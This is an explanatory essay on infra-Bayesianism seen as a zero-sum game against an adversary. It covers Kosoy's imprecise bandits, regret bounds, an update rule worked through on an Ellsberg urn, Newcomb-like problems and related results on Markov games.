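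Lorxus recommended *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* as a companion piece for readers who found the PDF too hard. A user called CarolusRenniusVitellius posted it in September 2023. It is aimed at the level of a high-school probability class and includes simple exercises with answers, though its author called it "80%-baked" and was still writing the answer sheet. Neither writer set out to explain the theory in the language of game theory.

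Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers not to start with their posts, because the notation is obsolete and they did not write them for teaching. They instead recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part series that Brittany Gelb published between May and December 2025. It covers the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, classical reinforcement learning, credal sets and laws, and decision processes. It ends with problems like Newcomb's.

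The fourth part, *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, comes closest to what Wentworth had requested. Gelb considers a conservation group that decides each year whether to protect a local population of tigers. If the group does nothing, the chance of extinction that year is between 8% and 20%, depending on how well connected the tigers' habitats are. Gelb then describes every problem of this type as a zero-sum game between the agent and Murphy. Both players see the current state, which in this example is whether the tigers survive. The agent acts, Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set for that state and action, and chance draws the next state from that distribution. The agent does not see which distribution Murphy picked.

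Game theorists already study such games, which they call single-controller stochastic games because only one player influences how the state changes. Gelb points out that the regret bounds for these games therefore also apply to this part of infra-Bayesianism. Wentworth wanted this kind of match between concepts and theorems, but it covers only problems in which the agent can see the whole state, and some laws do not fit that form. The match also appears in only one short passage of a series that otherwise explains the theory through credal sets and topology.

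## How far the translation holds, in the theory and in work up to 2026

Kosoy released *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* on 9 May 2024, a year after Wentworth announced the award. The paper states one part of infra-Bayesianism as a two-player zero-sum game. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in July 2025 with the subtitle *Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game*.

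### The published game

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Each arm usually has a fixed distribution of rewards, but Kosoy gives each arm a credal set instead. In every round the agent picks an arm, the adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set, and chance draws an outcome, which the agent sees. The adversary remembers all earlier rounds and may pick differently each time.

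In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor sets a patient's doses of several medicines every month, and the patient may then have any of three symptoms. How two of the symptoms respond to the doses depends on five numbers, which are fixed for each patient but differ between patients. The third may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The five numbers are the hypothesis, which the doctor can hope to learn, and the adversary controls the third symptom.

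Write v(x) for the lowest expected reward among the distributions in arm x's set, and V for the highest v(x) of any arm. Kosoy measures regret against V:

regret after N rounds = N × V − the lowest expected total reward to which the adversary can hold the agent.

This compares the agent with someone who knows every arm's credal set but not what the adversary will pick from it. Research on adversarial bandits usually compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight, which is a stricter standard. Kosoy points out that this standard isn't well defined here, because the adversary chooses an outcome only for the arm the agent picked.

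Wentworth's sample left open whether the adversary hears each call before choosing. In Kosoy's framework the adversary sees the arm first, so in the coin game with the arms "heads" and "tails" it hears each call, and V is 0.4. To get the 0.5 that a player with a secret coin can guarantee, a translator can make every probability of calling heads a separate arm, since Kosoy allows infinitely many arms. The adversary then sees the probability but not the toss. Her framework therefore covers both versions, but in its basic form one player moves after the other, and it does not need the minimax theorem.

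Her main theorem concerns hypotheses that fix some linear features of the average outcome and leave the rest to the adversary. She gives an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

(R / S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N,

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of linear conditions in each hypothesis, and R depends on their scale. S is small when the adversary's options only graze the edge of the range of possible outcomes. Because of the √N, playing 100 times as many rounds multiplies the bound by about 10, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

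In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved lower bounds which imply that no bound of this general form can leave out R or S. No algorithm can improve on the √N factor either. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, where every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √N.

The formula is more informative about how regret grows than about its size. In the doctor's case, R is at most 12, S is 1, D is 10 and W is 5, so the bound is about 4,600 × √N if the constant and logarithmic factors equal 1. If monthly rewards differ by at most 2, regret can't exceed 2N anyway, and the bound is lower than that only after about five million months.

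### Learning which game it is

Players of an ordinary zero-sum game know the rules, but Kosoy's agent knows which hypotheses are possible and not which is true. It therefore has to learn which game it is in while the adversary plays against it. Wentworth's sample had a single set B, so it didn't involve this kind of learning.

Kosoy used the prior over laws to answer the objection that infra-Bayesianism is pure worst-case thinking, under which an agent would expect a stroke at any moment. One law may cap the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent can learn that law and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

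The algorithm in her paper is pessimistic about the adversary but optimistic about the law. It keeps all the hypotheses that still fit the data, picks the one with the highest V, and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out a good part of the set. If the outcomes keep fitting this hypothesis, the agent loses little by acting on it. The algorithm uses no prior, but its guarantee holds for every law in the class, so it also holds on average under any prior.

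The agent may never find out which law is true. Kosoy and Pathak note that if the adversary never uses some of its options, the agent can't tell from any amount of data whether the law allows them. This doesn't matter, because unused options do the agent no harm.

How cautious the agent becomes depends on which questions its designer covers with a prior and which are left to Murphy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on a two-armed bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.3 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.7, but the agent isn't told which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The agent had a prior over which arm was better, but none over whether the world was risky. The researchers compared it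 with Bayesian agents that had a prior over whether the world was risky and always picked the arm with the higher expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

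The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, though, its caution led to a high median regret of 39.6. That equals 99 pulls of the worse arm, each of which loses 0.4 on average in a safe world. Kosoy's reply about the stroke does not help this agent, because its designers left the question of risk to Murphy. With a prior over that question as well, it would have been one of the Bayesians in the table.

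### Updating on evidence

In an ordinary game, a player can choose a complete policy at the start and follow it without needing a rule for updating. But a learner may want to replan as evidence comes in, and the obvious way to do that goes wrong with sets of distributions.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion, a variant of a puzzle by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Bet A pays $1 if a ball drawn at random is blue or green, and bet B pays $1 if it is red or green. A wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion. B wins with probability 1/3 if there are no green balls, so A is the maximin choice.

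Someone then looks at the ball and announces that it isn't green. A now wins only on blue and B only on red. Suppose the agent conditions every distribution on this news, as a Bayesian would. The worst case for B is an urn with no green balls, where the chance of red is 1/3. The worst case for A is an urn with 60 green balls and no blue ones, where A can't win. Maximin now picks B, so the agent would pay to swap A for B. Yet both bets win on green, so the agent's original choice of A mattered only if the ball wasn't green, which is what it has just learned.

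Appel and Kosoy's update rule, which Aryal and colleagues implemented, keeps information that conditioning throws away. Let g be the probability of green in a particular urn. Conditioning divides the probabilities of red and blue by 1 − g, so that they add up to 1. The infra-Bayesian rule leaves them undivided and adds what the agent would have won in the green case, which is g × $1 for either bet. The bets are then worth

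A: (2/3 − g) + g = 2/3

B: 1/3 + g, which is 1/3 in the worst case.

The agent stays with A. The table compares the two methods for three possible urns.

| Green balls | A after conditioning | B after conditioning | A with the infra-Bayesian rule | B with the infra-Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

The full rule also rescales the values, but this changes nothing in this example. With a single distribution, the two methods always agree, because adding the same amount to both bets or dividing both by the same number never changes which is better. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four bandit problems, and their agent with a single distribution behaved exactly like a Bayesian.

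In game terms, conditioning lets Murphy choose the urn again after the announcement. Against A he fills it with green balls, which does him no harm now that green is ruled out. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, he must keep the urn he chose before the draw. With 60 green balls in that urn, the agent would have won two times in three, and those wins count against Murphy. Grünwald and Halpern's two bookies differ in the same way, since one chooses before anyone sees the evidence and the other chooses after.

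The translation holds here and makes a difficult part of the 2020 posts easier to follow. The pairs of weights and winnings, which the posts call a-measures, are the score a player must keep to resume the original game halfway through. Unlike Bayes' rule, the update requires the agent to know what it would have won if things had gone differently, so it depends on the agent's goals as well as the evidence.

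### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes either a closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both the closed box and an open one ("two-boxing"). A predictor puts money in the closed box only if it expects the agent to one-box. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing.

If Murphy can freely choose whether the closed box is full, he leaves it empty. One-boxing then pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1, so a maximin agent two-boxes. With a perfect predictor, this agent gets $1, when one-boxing would have earned it $10.

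Appel and Kosoy's remedy is the "Nirvana trick", an extra rule about payoffs. If the agent one-boxes and finds the box empty, the predictor was wrong, and the rule gives the agent the best possible payoff. To prevent that, Murphy has to fill the box whenever the agent one-boxes. One-boxing therefore guarantees $10, while two-boxing still guarantees only $1, so a maximin agent one-boxes.

The trick looks like a hack, since nobody believes that an empty box leads to paradise. One reader complained that it is just a disguised belief that the predictor is never wrong. An evidential decision theorist, who treats their own choice as evidence about the prediction, could hold that belief without the trick and would also one-box.

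The reader was right about Newcomb's problem, but evidential decision theory and infra-Bayesianism differ in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. After seeing tails, the evidential decision theorist considers only the loss and refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts what its policy would have won on heads, just as it counted the green balls.

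Appel argued in defence that the problem can be stated without the trick. A law can directly give the possible histories for each policy, with $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing. The trick converts this into a problem where the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its policy, and Appel said that it follows directly from the mathematics of that conversion.

However, the conversion can distort the problem. Suppose both boxes are open, and a perfect predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. Murphy can choose an environment where the predictor expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong, and the most it can guarantee is $1. If the predictor sometimes errs at random, the agent has some chance of proving it wrong, and an infinite reward for doing so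 deters Murphy. A finite reward deters Murphy only if that chance is substantial.

Kosoy's bandit game can represent the original problem without the trick. Each arm has its own credal set, so the box can be full for the one-boxing arm and empty for the two-boxing arm. The game can also represent longer problems if each complete policy counts as an arm, although the number of policies soon becomes very large. Wentworth's formula also lets the box's contents depend on the agent's choice, since his environments are functions of the policy. A textbook game where both players choose independently from fixed lists of actions does not allow this dependence.

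Aryal and colleagues also let the set of distributions depend on the policy. Their agent one-boxed if the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed if it was below. With accuracy α, one-boxing earns 10α dollars on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so the two are equal at α = 0.55. But the agent knew α and all the payoffs, so Murphy had nothing to choose. The agent succeeded because its model let the prediction depend on its policy, and a Bayesian with the same model would have earned as much.

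### Theorems that already existed

Wentworth had asked whether game theorists already had theorems that served the same purpose. They had one, which Kosoy had mentioned under Demski's job advertisement. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues, presented the result in October 2020, two months after the first infra-Bayesian posts.

A Markov game has a state, like the position on a board, which changes according to what both players do. Tian and colleagues studied an agent that plays K episodes of H steps and sees the states and its own rewards, but never the opponent's actions. They first proved that the agent cannot match the best policy in hindsight unless K is at least of order 2^H, or about a billion episodes if H is 30. In their example, as with a combination lock, the agent gets the high reward only if all H of its choices are right. The opponent scrambles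 the states, so the agent learns nothing from a partly correct attempt. They then measured regret against the value of the game, as Kosoy later did, and gave an algorithm whose regret grows as K^(2/3).

This is an infra-Bayesian theorem in different words. For each state and each action of the agent, the opponent's actions and their mixtures produce a credal set, meaning a convex set of distributions over what happens next. Their opponent acts at the same time as the agent, whereas Kosoy's moves second. But because their bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, a translator can give the opponent a separate action for every plan of the form "if the agent does this, do that", which in effect lets it move second. In her 2025 paper, Kosoy agrees that the results of Tian and colleagues already have an infra-Bayesian reading.

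The answer to Wentworth's question is therefore yes for problems with finitely many states and actions in which the agent sees the whole state. Kosoy's own theorem, which was new as far as she knew, covers problems without states, but it allows infinitely many arms and its bound grows more slowly with time.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter standard, the value the game would have if the opponent could use only the policies it actually used. To meet this standard against an opponent who never changes policy, the agent must do nearly as well as the best response. This partly answers Matolcsi's complaint that an agent can have low regret without doing any better when Murphy does less harm than he could. The paper's algorithm has regret of order √K against an opponent who changes policy little, but of order K^(2/3) in the worst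 case.

An agent that relies on past averages is slow to notice when an opponent turns hostile. Suppose the opponent is harmless for 990,000 episodes, and then the agent loses 1 point in each of the next 10,000. Its average loss is still only 0.01 points per episode. In November 2026 the same researchers, Liu, Luo and colleagues, overcame this problem in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, which proves regret of order √K over K episodes against any opponent. For a million episodes, √K is 1,000, while K^(2/3) is 10,000. But the algorithm is impractical to run, because the number of candidate predictions it has to weigh grows exponentially with the number of states.

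Kosoy and Pathak studied how much computation Kosoy's bandit game requires, using the name "robust bandits", which Appel and Kosoy had given the game in 2025. Part of their motivation comes from game theory. Suppose Alice and Bob each try to learn the other's strategy, and each assumes that it belongs to some class. The strategy that learns well against everything in the class may itself lie outside the class, in which case at least one of them faces an opponent outside their hypothesis class. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, an instance of non-realizability.

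In their version of the game, the adversary picks the law at the start and then a distribution in every round. They found a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. It works when the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each law consists of linear conditions on the average outcome. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP.
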